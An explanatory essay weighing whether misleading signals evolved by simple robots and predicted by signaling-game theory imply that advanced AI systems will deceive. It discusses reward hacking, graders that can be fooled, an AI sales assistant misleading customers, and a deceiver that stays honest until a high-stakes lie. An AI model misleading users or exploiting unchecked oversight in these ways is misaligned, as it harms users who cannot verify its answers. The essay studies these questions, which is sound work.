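# What emergent deception in simple games implies about deception by advanced AI

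## What are these experiments, and what are they said to show about AI?

Emergent deception in simple games is misleading signaling by robots or learning programs that nobody programmed to mislead. Researchers put small agents into a game, reward them for something ordinary such as finding food, and observe the signals they develop. In some of these games, the signals have misled other agents and benefited the senders. Writers on AI safety cite such results as evidence about the future behavior of far more capable systems.

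*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes a well-known experiment with simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, with no penalty for doing so. The experimenters scored the robots on time spent at the food minus time spent at the poison, and bred each new generation from high scorers. When colony members were unrelated and robots were selected by their individual scores, the robots evolved to light up far from the food, and other robots still tended to drive toward blue light. This misdirection helped the signaling robot because only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once, so a rival that went elsewhere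 left more room. In the other arrangements that the experimenters tried, the lights helped the colony.

People quickly began to connect these robots to AI in general. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) suggested that the robots' behavior might make readers think about how future intelligent machines will behave. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on persuasion between language models, said that teams of robots had "spontaneously developed deceptive strategies" against competitors, though the robots that followed the lights belonged to the same colonies as the robots that lit them. People infer, roughly, that because these robots misled others once it benefited them, without being told to, a much more capable AI will do the same. Judging that inference requires knowing what kind of game the robots were in and how the breeding changed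 them.

### Signals, actions and payoffs

The standard model is the signaling game. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it, and *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) sets out its modern form. The game has two agents, a sender and a receiver. The world is in one of several *states*. The sender sees the state but can only respond by sending a *signal*. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an *action*. The state and the action together determine each agent's *payoff*, and the two payoffs may differ. A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's rule assigns an action to each signal. A toy version may have just two states, two signals and two actions.

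The robot arena fits this model loosely, because every robot was a sender and a receiver at the same time. The state is whether the sender is near food, near poison or near neither; the signal is the light, on or off; the action is to drive toward the light or away from it. A robot earned one point for each twentieth of a second on the food and lost one for each twentieth of a second on the poison.

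Economists call the robots' kind of signal *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as communication that is costless, binds nobody, and cannot be verified by the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that sending a costless message does not directly change anyone's payoff, but payoffs can change a great deal once somebody acts on it. A robot lost nothing by running its lamp, but it could lose its place at the food if the light drew a crowd. A robot that saw a distant blue light could check it only by driving over.

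Farrell and Rabin illustrate the role of incentives with a firm, Rayco, that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Rayco wants to match the job to Sally's ability, which only Sally knows. If Sally would also be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to misstate her ability. Now suppose the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. In their example, a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the other, while Rayco gets 0 and 3, so she gains if Rayco mistakenly gives her the demanding job. Here, *diverging incentives* means that the sender gains if the receiver acts differently from how a well-informed receiver would. But Rayco also knows that Sally has a motive to mislead it, so she may not succeed.

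### How selection and learning change the agents

Lewis assumed that sender and receiver choose their rules rationally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption and let natural selection or simple learning shape the rules instead. His version is the relevant one for the robots, whose "brains" had thirty connections and could not reason about rivals. Natural selection and learning are both *optimizers*, processes that change agents so that they score higher.

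*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes how evolutionary selection works on robots. Each robot has a genome, a string of characters that sets the strength of the connections between its sensors and its motors. The first genomes are random, so the first robots behave randomly. The experimenters measure each robot's *fitness*, its score on the task, and keep the genomes of the best. They pair those genomes, swap segments between them, change a few characters at random, and test the new generation. They repeat the process, often for hundreds of generations. In these experiments no robot learns during its life, and the population changes because some genomes are copied more than others.

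In *reinforcement learning* the agent itself changes. It tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. This looks like a different process, but at one level the arithmetic is identical. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, took a language model in training and derived for it the equation that George Price had published in 1970 for natural selection. For a trait that one can read off an output, such as whether an answer is misleading, the equation reduces to

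ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is an output's trait score, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The trait spreads if training makes the outputs that have it more likely.

Suppose, for example, that one answer in ten is misleading and that a training step makes each misleading answer 1.5 times as likely. The misleading share rises from 10% to 15%, and the covariance is that difference, 0.05. If no answer is ever misleading, the share stays at zero, however strongly training would have rewarded misleading answers. Breeding avoids this limit because mutation keeps supplying new variants. The equation also has no term for what the designers intended or what the agent is trying to do.

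That last point is much of what people mean by "emergent". Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, apply the idea to an AI that deceives a human as a result of what it learns, although no human intended it to. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a study of signaling agents that learn by reinforcement, contrasts them with older models in which the modeler lists the possible strategies at the outset and selection only changes how common each one is, so no new strategy can appear. The misplaced blue lights were emergent in both senses. Light was not part of the scoring rule, and a later review, *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, notes that the scenario did not especially encourage communication of any kind.

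But a behavior that nobody programmed can still be rewarded. Because the robots crowded each other out at the food, a robot could gain points by lighting up elsewhere, and selection on individual scores gave higher-scoring robots more offspring. "Emergent" means that the behavior arose without being programmed, which leaves open whether the environment rewarded it from the start. Words like "spontaneously" tend to obscure that question, and a good part of the disagreement about what the robots imply for AI depends on it.

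### Three readings of the result

The most modest reading is that the robots are an *existence proof*, meaning they show that something can happen, but not how often or under what wider conditions. Floreano and colleagues made this kind of claim when they wrote that deceptive signaling "can evolve in groups of robots with simple neural networks". This predicts very little about an advanced AI system, and doesn't establish how likely one is to deceive. But it does undercut two reassuring assumptions, that a system will not mislead because nobody programmed it to, and that misleading others requires a sophisticated mind.

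The *regularity claim* is much stronger. It holds that deception arises predictably wherever incentives diverge, in advanced AI as in simple agents. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues come close to this in their survey *AI Deception* (2025), writing that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors when triggered by external conditions". Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion from biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that evolution favors agents that can deceive others and themselves. *Evolving Deception: When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins* (2026) presents deception among competing language-model agents as an adaptive outcome. Park and colleagues make a softer claim in an earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), where they call deception especially likely when developers train a system to win games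 with a social element.

If the regularity claim is right, an advanced AI system will mislead its users or overseers whenever it stands to gain from their mistake, even in situations its training never covered. But the word "inevitably" is too strong, because Chen and colleagues make deception conditional on enough capability and an external trigger. Their triggers include gaps in supervision, unfamiliar situations and pressure from the environment. That list is so broad that one could explain away almost any honest system by saying its trigger had not come yet. The claim is testable only if someone names the trigger beforehand.

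The *exploitation claim* holds that toy results show only that optimizers find whatever behavior is rewarded in the environment they are given. Peter Park, the first author of the 2023 survey, said something close to this in the press release for its journal publication, carried by Scimex as *Byte-size lies*. Park thinks deception arises because it turned out to be the best way to do well at the training task. Taken at face value, this means that predictions about an advanced AI system depend on what its training rewarded. We should expect misleading answers from a system whose training rewarded them, but the toy results give no reason to expect them from one whose training reliably rewarded honest answers.

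Someone who accepts the exploitation claim could still expect as much deception as anyone on the regularity side, if they also think that graders are easy to fool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as continuous optimization toward outputs that a grader scores highly. If the grader can be fooled, training rewards outputs that fool it. Scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture is called *reward hacking*.

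Which of the two claims is right matters mostly because it determines what we need to know to predict deception. If the regularity claim is right, we could forecast deception from incentives alone, by listing the situations in which an AI system would gain from a person's false belief. If the exploitation claim is right, that list is of little use until we also know what the training rewarded, and two systems with the same incentives may behave quite differently. The regularity claim also suggests removing conflicts of interest or watching every place where they occur, while the exploitation claim suggests focusing on the graders.

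The robot experiments cannot settle this by themselves. The points a robot gained by misleading its rivals also determined which genomes survived, so the robot's incentive and its training reward were the same. The observations therefore fit both the claim that robots mislead when they stand to gain and the claim that they mislead when training rewards it.

### How a language model differs from a toy agent

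The two can differ in a language model because developers build it in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and so learns to continue a passage the way a person might. Park and colleagues note that such models also pick up people's false claims. According to Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, pretraining is usually followed by *midtraining* (further training on a narrower choice of text), *supervised fine-tuning* (the model imitates example answers), and then heavy reinforcement learning (people or programs grade the model's own outputs). Developers use these later stages to make the model more capable, helpful and honest.

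A robot with random wiring has to discover misdirection by chance. A language model has already learned a lot of it from human writing, which is full of lies, bluffs and sales talk, and it has learned a lot of candor too. In terms of Price's equation, both traits are already there for training to multiply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea to forecast how a model's behaviors will change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behavior is after supervised fine-tuning and how strongly the reward favors it. Neither factor is enough on its own, and the robot experiments give evidence only about the reward, and only for a random starting point. A language model has less to discover than the robots did, but it has also had training against deception, which the robots never had.

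The signals also differ, since blue light meant nothing until selection gave it a use, whereas a language model writes in words its readers already understand. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The robots could not do this within a lifetime, and their response to the light could change only over generations.

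Training and use also differ more for language models than for the robots. The experimenters judged the robots in the same game that had shaped them, whereas people use language models for tasks that no grader ever scored. For example, a shop might take an assistant that was rewarded in training for accurate product comparisons and instruct it to sell as much of one brand as it can. A customer's false belief would then serve the assistant's assigned goal, although training never rewarded the assistant for creating one. The regularity claim implies that the assistant will mislead the customer, while the exploitation claim implies that the robots give no reason to expect this.

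## Does game theory predict deception wherever interests diverge?

Whether the shop's assistant misleads anybody depends partly on the customer. A customer who knows the shop is pushing one brand can discount the praise or ignore it, and praise that every customer ignores earns the shop nothing. Game theorists' results don't support the regularity claim as it stands. In many of their models, when interests diverge, the sender stays vague or the receiver stops listening.

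These results describe *equilibria*, which are pairs of rules, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own rule. The receiver's rule must therefore be a good response to what the sender actually does, including any lying. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Economists call this *babbling*. It is stable because the receiver can't learn anything from the messages, and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores them.

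In some games, babbling is the only equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the example of a sender who wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the state. Sally is in that position when she wants the demanding job whether or not she is able to do it. She would claim to be able either way, so her claim tells Rayco nothing. Rayco decides as if she had kept quiet, which means she can't deceive Rayco even though she has an incentive to.

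Other conflicts leave room for honesty. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to take one and doesn't care which. The buyer will take at most one and may buy nothing. The seller can credibly say which product is better, because it has no reason to lie about that, but it can't credibly say that both are wonderful. In the worked example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too.

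### Vague messages under partial conflict

The standard model of partly conflicting interests comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version, the state s is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees s and sends any message it likes, and the receiver then chooses a number a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(a − s)²

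sender: −(a − s − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal s, while the sender wants a to exceed s by an amount b, the *bias*. For example, an adviser may know how good an investment is and want clients to put in slightly more than they should.

Suppose b is 1/20 and the receiver believes any number it hears. A sender that sees 0.50 then does best to say 0.55. Once the receiver learns that senders add 0.05, it subtracts 0.05. The sender then does better by adding 0.10, so the receiver subtracts more. There is no amount of exaggeration at which both would stop adjusting, so exact numbers can't be part of an equilibrium.

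Rough statements can be credible because they rule out small exaggerations and make large ones unattractive. In the most informative equilibrium at b = 1/20, the sender reveals only which of three intervals contains the state: 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, or 0.467 to 1. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of that interval, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. The cutoffs are the states at which the sender is indifferent between two reports. For example, a sender that sees exactly 0.133 would like the receiver to choose 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. A sender that sees 0.10 would like 0.15. The smallest exaggeration available to it is to claim the middle interval, but the receiver would then choose 0.300, which is farther from 0.15 than 0.067 is, so the sender prefers to report the low interval truthfully.

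The same reasoning gives the general pattern. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out, and at b = 1/20 the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the limit on the number of intervals as the largest whole number N for which

2bN(N − 1) < 1

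At b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. The maximum is seven at a bias of 0.01 and two at a bias of 0.12. At b = 1/4, two intervals would make the left side exactly 1, and it must be less than 1. At this bias or any larger one, the only interval is the whole range, and the sender conveys nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

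The sender in this model always wants the receiver to overestimate the state, but on average the receiver does not. A receiver that hears the middle message correctly believes that the state lies between 0.133 and 0.467. Its choice is usually a little too high or too low, but these errors cancel, so its choices average 0.5 over all states, the same as if it had always known the true state.

The conflict still leaves both the sender and the receiver worse off. At b = 1/20, the receiver's average squared error is about 0.016, and the sender's average loss is larger by b², which is 0.0025. With complete honesty, the receiver's error would be zero and the sender would lose only 0.0025. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that before the sender sees the state, it would prefer a fully informed receiver to any equilibrium of the game, but it can't commit to honesty. Sobel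 also shows that every outcome of the Crawford–Sobel model can occur without deception.

When there are only a few states, as in most toy experiments, complete honesty can be the sender's best strategy even when its interests conflict with the receiver's. One of Wolitzky's examples has four states spaced 1/4 apart, and the sender always wants a choice higher than the true state by a fixed amount, the bias. If the bias is 3/16 and the receiver believes what it hears, the truth leaves the choice 3/16 from what the sender wants, while claiming the next state up leaves it only 1/16 away, so the sender does better by lying. If the bias is below 1/8, the same lie would leave the choice further from what the sender wants than the truth would, so the sender does best by telling the truth.

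It is less clear that learning programs reach the equilibria these calculations predict. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats the number of intervals as a limit that no reinforcement learning agent can exceed, whatever its design, so agents with partly conflicting rewards develop coarse messages even when they could send more detailed ones. But *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) found that agents trained by reward in the biased game never settled into its equilibria. Every simulation with a biased sender ended in cycling, as senders in some states kept switching to messages used in higher states. The limit applies to agents that have settled, but while the meanings of messages are still shifting, a receiver that relies on an old meaning can make mistakes that benefit the sender.

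### Reporting a coin toss to an opponent

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the two agents' interests still overlap a good deal. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies a game in which their interests are completely opposed. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it, truthfully or falsely. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if it gets the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. If diverging incentives alone led to deception, deception should succeed here.

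In equilibrium, half of the reports are false, and receivers believe half of all reports. Suppose instead that 60% were false. A receiver that disbelieved every report would be right 60% of the time, so receivers would start disbelieving reports, and senders would then do better by telling the truth. One side can gain by changing unless both proportions are one half. At that point, the coin has come up heads half the time whichever side the sender reports, so the receiver learns nothing from the report, and the sender wins as often as it would with no communication.

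In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) gives the general argument for games with opposed interests. If a message carried information, the receiver would use it to do better and the sender would do worse, so the sender would rather send something uninformative. Counting false statements is therefore a poor way to measure deception. In the coin game, half of all reports are lies, but receivers are no less accurate than they would be without the reports.

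Vieira and Fontanari also ask what happens when the players start away from equilibrium and strategies spread according to their success. Let x be the share of senders that lie and y the share of receivers that believe. In very large populations,

dx/dt ∝ x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt ∝ −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Lying spreads while most receivers believe, and belief declines while most senders lie. Once most receivers disbelieve, true messages fool them, so truth-telling spreads and belief eventually recovers. The populations circle forever around the point where half of senders lie and half of receivers believe, without getting closer to it. Senders do well for part of each cycle. For example, when 80% of senders lie and 80% of receivers believe, senders fool receivers in 68% of encounters. But the two equations imply that gains and losses cancel over a full cycle, so on average senders fool receivers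 exactly half the time.

Small populations behave differently. Vieira and Fontanari simulated groups, often of 100 senders and 100 receivers, in which players copied more successful players in their own role. Chance eventually eliminated one of the two strategies in each role, and the side that kept both strategies longer could exploit the other. For instance, if every sender became a liar while some receivers still disbelieved, the receivers all came to disbelieve and won from then on. The side with more at stake copied success faster, so it tended to lose a strategy first and then lose the game. With equal stakes, a quarter of the runs ended with liars permanently fooling believers, and another quarter ended with truthful senders permanently fooling receivers who had all stopped believing.

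So deception can last in this model, but only because a strategy that has died out never comes back. Vieira and Fontanari show that disbelievers can invade a population of liars and believers. A single disbeliever, reintroduced by mutation, would do better than everyone around it and leave more copies. The robots were bred with mutation in every generation, so the cycles are probably a better guide to experiments of that kind than the permanent victories.

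### Why lasting deception depends on honest signals

Some deception persists even when receivers are free to adapt. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) mentions predatory fireflies whose females copy the flashes of females of another species, then kill the males that fly toward them. If the males evolved to ignore such flashes, they would avoid the predators but also miss their real mates.

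Some invented numbers show how this can be stable. Say that a male gains 1 by answering an honest flash, loses 4 by answering a false one, and gets 0 if he ignores it. If a share p of the flashes is honest, answering is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. When more than a fifth of the flashes are false, males that ignore them do better and become more common, and the predators start to go hungry. As the predators become rarer, answering becomes worthwhile again. The success of a false signal thus depends on how common false signals already are, which biologists call *frequency dependence*. A predator would gain from a male's mistake at any value of p. It can go on getting that gain only while honest flashes outnumber false ones by more than four to one.

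In this equilibrium, the males' overall response fits the true proportions, but each male that flies to a predator has made a fatal mistake because of the predator's signal. Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if some other message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, and a mixture of honest and false signals can meet that test in equilibrium. So equilibrium theory allows for deception, but predicts that receivers will stop responding if there is too much of it.

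That limit can allow a lot of deception. If the receiver gains 4 from heeding an honest signal and loses only 1 from heeding a false one, responding is worthwhile as long as more than 20% of signals are honest, so a receiver can be right to respond even when most signals are false. Alarm calls plausibly have similar payoffs, since fleeing from nothing loses an animal a little feeding time, while ignoring a real warning may kill it. Searcy and Nowicki note that deception can be "the rule rather than the exception" when honest signals are valuable enough and false ones do little enough harm.

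Biologists have already debated a version of the argument about AI. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to manipulate each other, and that any information in the signals is likely to be false. Searcy and Nowicki think this view has a critical flaw because it doesn't explain why natural selection would keep receivers responding. In their book, they review evidence on begging chicks, birdsong, frog calls and crustacean weapon displays, among other signals, and conclude that animal communication is largely reliable and that this reliability gives deceivers their opportunity. Their later chapter, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), reports some deception within species in aggression, courtship, warnings about predators and begging.

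This evidence applies only partly to robots' lamps or written text, because much of the honesty in animal signals comes from physical constraints that cheap talk lacks. A peacock's train takes a lot of energy to grow and carry, and a small frog's short vocal cords can't easily produce a deep croak. The sample is also biased, because signals that deceivers had made worthless would tend to disappear, leaving biologists with mostly reliable ones to study. The evidence does support the narrower point that receivers eventually stop responding to signals that do them more harm than good.

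### Receivers that fail to adjust

The argument so far relies on *co-adaptation*, in which receivers change how they respond as senders change what they signal. A defender of the regularity claim can reply that people dealing with advanced AI may adapt too slowly, or may have no way to learn that they should adapt. This is a good reply, and much of the support for it comes from the theory itself.

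Slow adaptation is the simplest case. Suppose 90% of the receivers in the coin game believe what they hear, and receivers change their habits slowly, while senders can switch between truth and lies at will. The senders will lie, fooling 90% of the receivers at first, and they will keep some advantage until only half the receivers believe them. If that takes a thousand rounds, the receivers do badly the whole time. This doesn't contradict Vieira and Fontanari's result that the slower side wins, which arises because the faster side gets stuck with a single strategy. A language model can give a true or a false answer to almost any question, so it doesn't get stuck in that way.

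Receivers may also respond to a signal for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Searcy and Nowicki allow that an uninformative signal may persist if it exploits a bias in the receiver's senses. A similar bias may explain why the robots were still somewhat attracted to blue light after it had become a poor guide to food.

The receivers in these models can't check messages, but deception can still fail because they know how often such messages are false. In practice, people have to learn this by finding out afterwards whether messages were true. A client who sees how an investment turned out can learn to discount the adviser's enthusiasm, but someone who asks for summaries of documents they will never read can't learn from experience how often the summaries are false.

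Partial checking can make senders more honest, but it doesn't eliminate deception. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a lie detector to a game with opposed interests. The detector sometimes misses lies and sometimes gives false alarms. Detectors that catch a large share of lies lead to more honest signaling than detectors that merely avoid false alarms. Full honesty is still not an equilibrium, and in some settings the deceptive sender does better when the detector is more accurate, perhaps because receivers put more trust in whatever gets past a good detector.

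Crawford's lecture is about credulity. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans concentrated too much of their defense at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford treats the fake army as a nearly costless message between enemies, which in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored. He argues that it worked because people in an unfamiliar situation start with a message's literal meaning and then reason only a step or two about the sender's motives. The simplest receiver believes the message, a sender who expects to be believed lies, and a receiver who expects that lie disbelieves the message.

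If most players reason in this limited way, a fully sophisticated sender can tailor its message to the most common type of receiver. In Crawford's model, even a sophisticated receiver may then be deceived, because it can't tell whether a message comes from a simple sender or a sophisticated one. If sophisticated players are common, the result is the same as if nobody had communicated. In laboratory cheap-talk games, players also tend to be more truthful and more trusting than equilibrium predicts. Crawford expects equilibrium to predict behavior better where the same situation recurs many times, since even unsophisticated players can learn it with enough repetition. People encountering a new AI system for the first time would have had little such practice.

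A receiver may not even be worse off for being credulous. In the Crawford–Sobel game with b = 1/20, if the sender adds 0.05 to the true value and the receiver believes the result, the receiver's squared error is about 0.0025. In the most informative equilibrium, where nobody is deceived, the error is about 0.016. The credulous receiver does better because a slightly inflated number is still far more informative than a vague one. It could improve further by subtracting 0.05, but it would have to know the bias. A small, steady exaggeration could therefore continue for a long time without giving receivers much reason to look for it.

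In the simple models, the receiver knows the sender's bias. Crawford describes a 1985 model by Sobel in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and so does an enemy until a sufficiently important opportunity to lie comes along, when it uses up its reputation on that one lie. Counting false messages would make this enemy look almost perfectly honest, but its record would be weak evidence about how it will behave when the stakes are highest. Of the results discussed here, this is the closest to what people fear from advanced AI.

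People who use AI resemble vulnerable receivers. They rarely know what a model's training rewarded, and they often can't learn whether an answer was right. If most answers are useful, they have good reason to keep listening, just as the male fireflies do. But people can change their habits far faster than a population of robots can evolve, and one person who catches a model misleading them can warn others. Theory therefore gives different predictions for different uses of the same system. A customer who buys a bad kettle on the shop assistant's advice will find out within a week and trust it less, but the assistant could exaggerate about life insurance for years because customers may never find out that they bought the wrong policy.

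## What did the robot evolution experiments find?

Each robot both sent and received signals, so the two roles could evolve equally fast, which in theory should limit deception. Floreano and colleagues bred their robots under four sets of rules, and misleading signals evolved under only one. A later study of that case found that the robots had mostly stopped revealing where the food was, which is milder than sending rivals the wrong way.

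### The arena and the robots

The arena was three meters square, with the food and the poison toward opposite corners. Both gave off red light that a robot could see from anywhere, but to tell them apart it had to drive onto the paper disc under one of them, which was gray for food and black for poison. Blue light was potentially useful because a robot could use it to tell food from poison at a distance.

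Each robot's neural network had ten inputs and three outputs. One input registered contact with food and another contact with poison. The other eight gave the amount of red and of blue in each quarter of the robot's all-round view. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched the lamp on or off. Every input fed directly into every output, making 30 connections. The genome stored the strength of each connection as an eight-bit number, for 240 bits in all. The robot's only memory came from the contact inputs, which faded to about a third of their strength within a second after it left the food or the poison.

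Even a network this simple can evolve to switch the lamp off at food. If the connection from the food input to the lamp is negative enough, the lamp switches off whenever the robot touches food, while a strongly positive connection keeps it on. Mutation can turn a negative connection into a positive one, or the reverse, by flipping one or two bits.

Each population consisted of 100 colonies of ten robots. Each colony went through ten one-minute trials, and the experimenters used the results to breed the next generation, repeating this for 500 generations. For each set of rules, they ran 20 separate populations, or *replicates*, each starting from new random genomes, and another 20 with the lamps disabled. This would have taken about 150 years with physical robots in a single arena, so they ran the evolution in a simulator.

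### Four breeding rules

The experimenters ran four treatments, combining two kinds of colony with two ways of selecting parents. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 members of the 20 best colonies.

Both choices affect whether a robot's interests diverge from its neighbors'. Suppose that a robot's light at the food helps others find it sooner and earns them 200 points in total, while the extra crowding costs the robot itself 40. (These numbers are invented.) If the others are clones, they carry the same genome, and that genome comes out 160 points ahead. If they are unrelated, the robot's genome simply loses 40. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general rule in 1964. A helpful trait spreads when

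rB > C

where r is the relatedness between helper and helped, B is the benefit to those helped, and C is the cost to the helper. In the robot colonies r was either 1 or 0.

Selecting whole colonies for breeding also aligned the robots' interests. A robot that lit up at the food might lose points, but it raised its colony's average, and every member of a winning colony could become a parent regardless of its own score. Only unrelated robots selected on their individual scores had nothing to gain from helping a neighbor.

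The populations with disabled lamps served as controls. These robots also became good foragers, and more than half found the food within 30 seconds, but how good they became depended on the breeding rule. Clones selected by colony did best, and unrelated robots selected by colony did worst. Floreano and colleagues therefore compared each of the four treatments with its own control, to separate the effect of the lamps from these differences.

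| Colony members | Parents | Signals that evolved | Colony scores compared with disabled lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Lights at the food or at the poison, with matching responses | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | The same two systems | Higher |
| Unrelated robots | Best colonies | The same two systems | Higher |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Lights away from the food, which most populations still approached | Lower |

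In a doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) reports that the gains in the first three treatments were between 7.1% and 16.7%, and the loss in the fourth was 4.7%.

The helpful signals took two forms. Of the 20 populations of clones selected by colony, 12 evolved to light up at the food and drive toward blue light. The other eight lit up at the poison, and seven of them evolved to avoid blue light. Either system lets a robot work out which red source is the food, but lighting up at the food worked better. On the thesis's scale, where a robot that spent the whole trial at the food would score 1, populations that lit up at the food averaged 0.43 and those that lit up at the poison averaged 0.33.

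Even so, no population in this treatment switched to the better system during the last 200 generations. Any first step toward it lowered scores, because a robot that changed only its signals would have sent its clones the wrong way, and one that changed only its response would have driven to the poison. In the other two helpful treatments, robots that used the poison system lit up for only 18% to 24% of their time at the poison, compared with 82% here. Switching therefore disrupted less, and four of those populations did switch.

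So the incentives explain why these signals were helpful, but not which signals a population evolved. Similarly, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities* (Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, 2012), 20 populations of simulated robots evolved different signaling strategies, apparently through chance events. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but populations that used it won in competition with the others. Signals are therefore hard to predict from incentives alone, even when the robots' interests agree.

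### Lights away from the food

All 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots evolved to light up far from the food. In 17 of them, robots still tended to approach blue light, although one would expect them to avoid or at least ignore it. The experimenters tested this by placing a robot half a meter from a stationary lit robot and checking half a second later whether it had moved closer.

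Floreano and colleagues explained the attraction to blue light by the order in which the behaviors evolved. At first the robots lit their lamps at random. They then evolved to find the food and stay there, so most of the blue light came from the crowd around it. The light was an honest cue to food, although no robot was signaling, and robots that drove toward it found food faster and left more offspring. Once robots followed blue light, selection began to favor those that went dark at the food and lit up elsewhere.

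The 2007 evidence for this account was suggestive. In a side experiment with lamps that flashed at random, robots evolved to approach blue light. In the main experiment, the robots' attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the attraction had evolved when the light was a better guide. But the paper did not trace how the signals and responses changed from the first generation onward.

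### How the robots came to hide the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, did trace this. They again bred 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots for 500 generations, this time with 33 connections per network. In one version, the lamps flashed at random throughout. In the other, the robots' use of their lamps could evolve.

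To measure how much the blue light gave away, they divided a robot's view into quarters and ranked the quarters from most to least blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in the bluest quarter, the second bluest, and so on. If these four proportions are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the information in the light is

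I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

If the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters, I is 0. If it is always in the quarter with the same rank, I is 1.

When the robots' lamps flashed at random, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere from generation 3 on, and after generation 9 the robots were reliably attracted to it. This confirms the first half of the 2007 account, since the robots had no control over their lamps and the crowd near the food was enough to make the light informative.

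When lamp use could evolve, the robots started out the same way, with their lamps on about half the time everywhere. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, about the value it would have if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. Information then fell steeply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

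The receivers' attraction to blue light kept rising until generation 36, twenty generations after the information it carried had peaked, and then declined until about generation 200. Slow receivers are one of the conditions under which senders can, in theory, gain an advantage, and this looks like a short period of that kind. The lag doesn't prove that receivers did worse by following the light, because a less informative light may still be worth following.

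The robots' lights still gave some information about where the food was, and robots were still slightly attracted to them on average. Between generations 36 and 500, average attraction was 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always approaching), compared with about 0.2 for robots whose lamps flashed at random. Individual robots varied widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. About a third of robots tended to avoid blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

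### Why selection weakened

A robot that lights up at the food loses points only if other robots come. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that early on its light attracts two extra rivals and it loses 30 points for each. Going dark then saves it 60 points, easily enough to affect who reproduces. If robots later respond so weakly that the light attracts an extra rival only one time in ten, going dark saves an average of 3 points, which is small compared with the effect of where a robot happens to start. As robots hide the food better, blue light becomes less useful for finding it, other robots follow the light less, and hiding helps less. Meanwhile mutation, which changes two or three bits in the average new genome, keeps producing robots that light up at the food.

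Mitri and colleagues argue that these forces balance at a low but stable level of information. This is plausible, but their evidence is mixed. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

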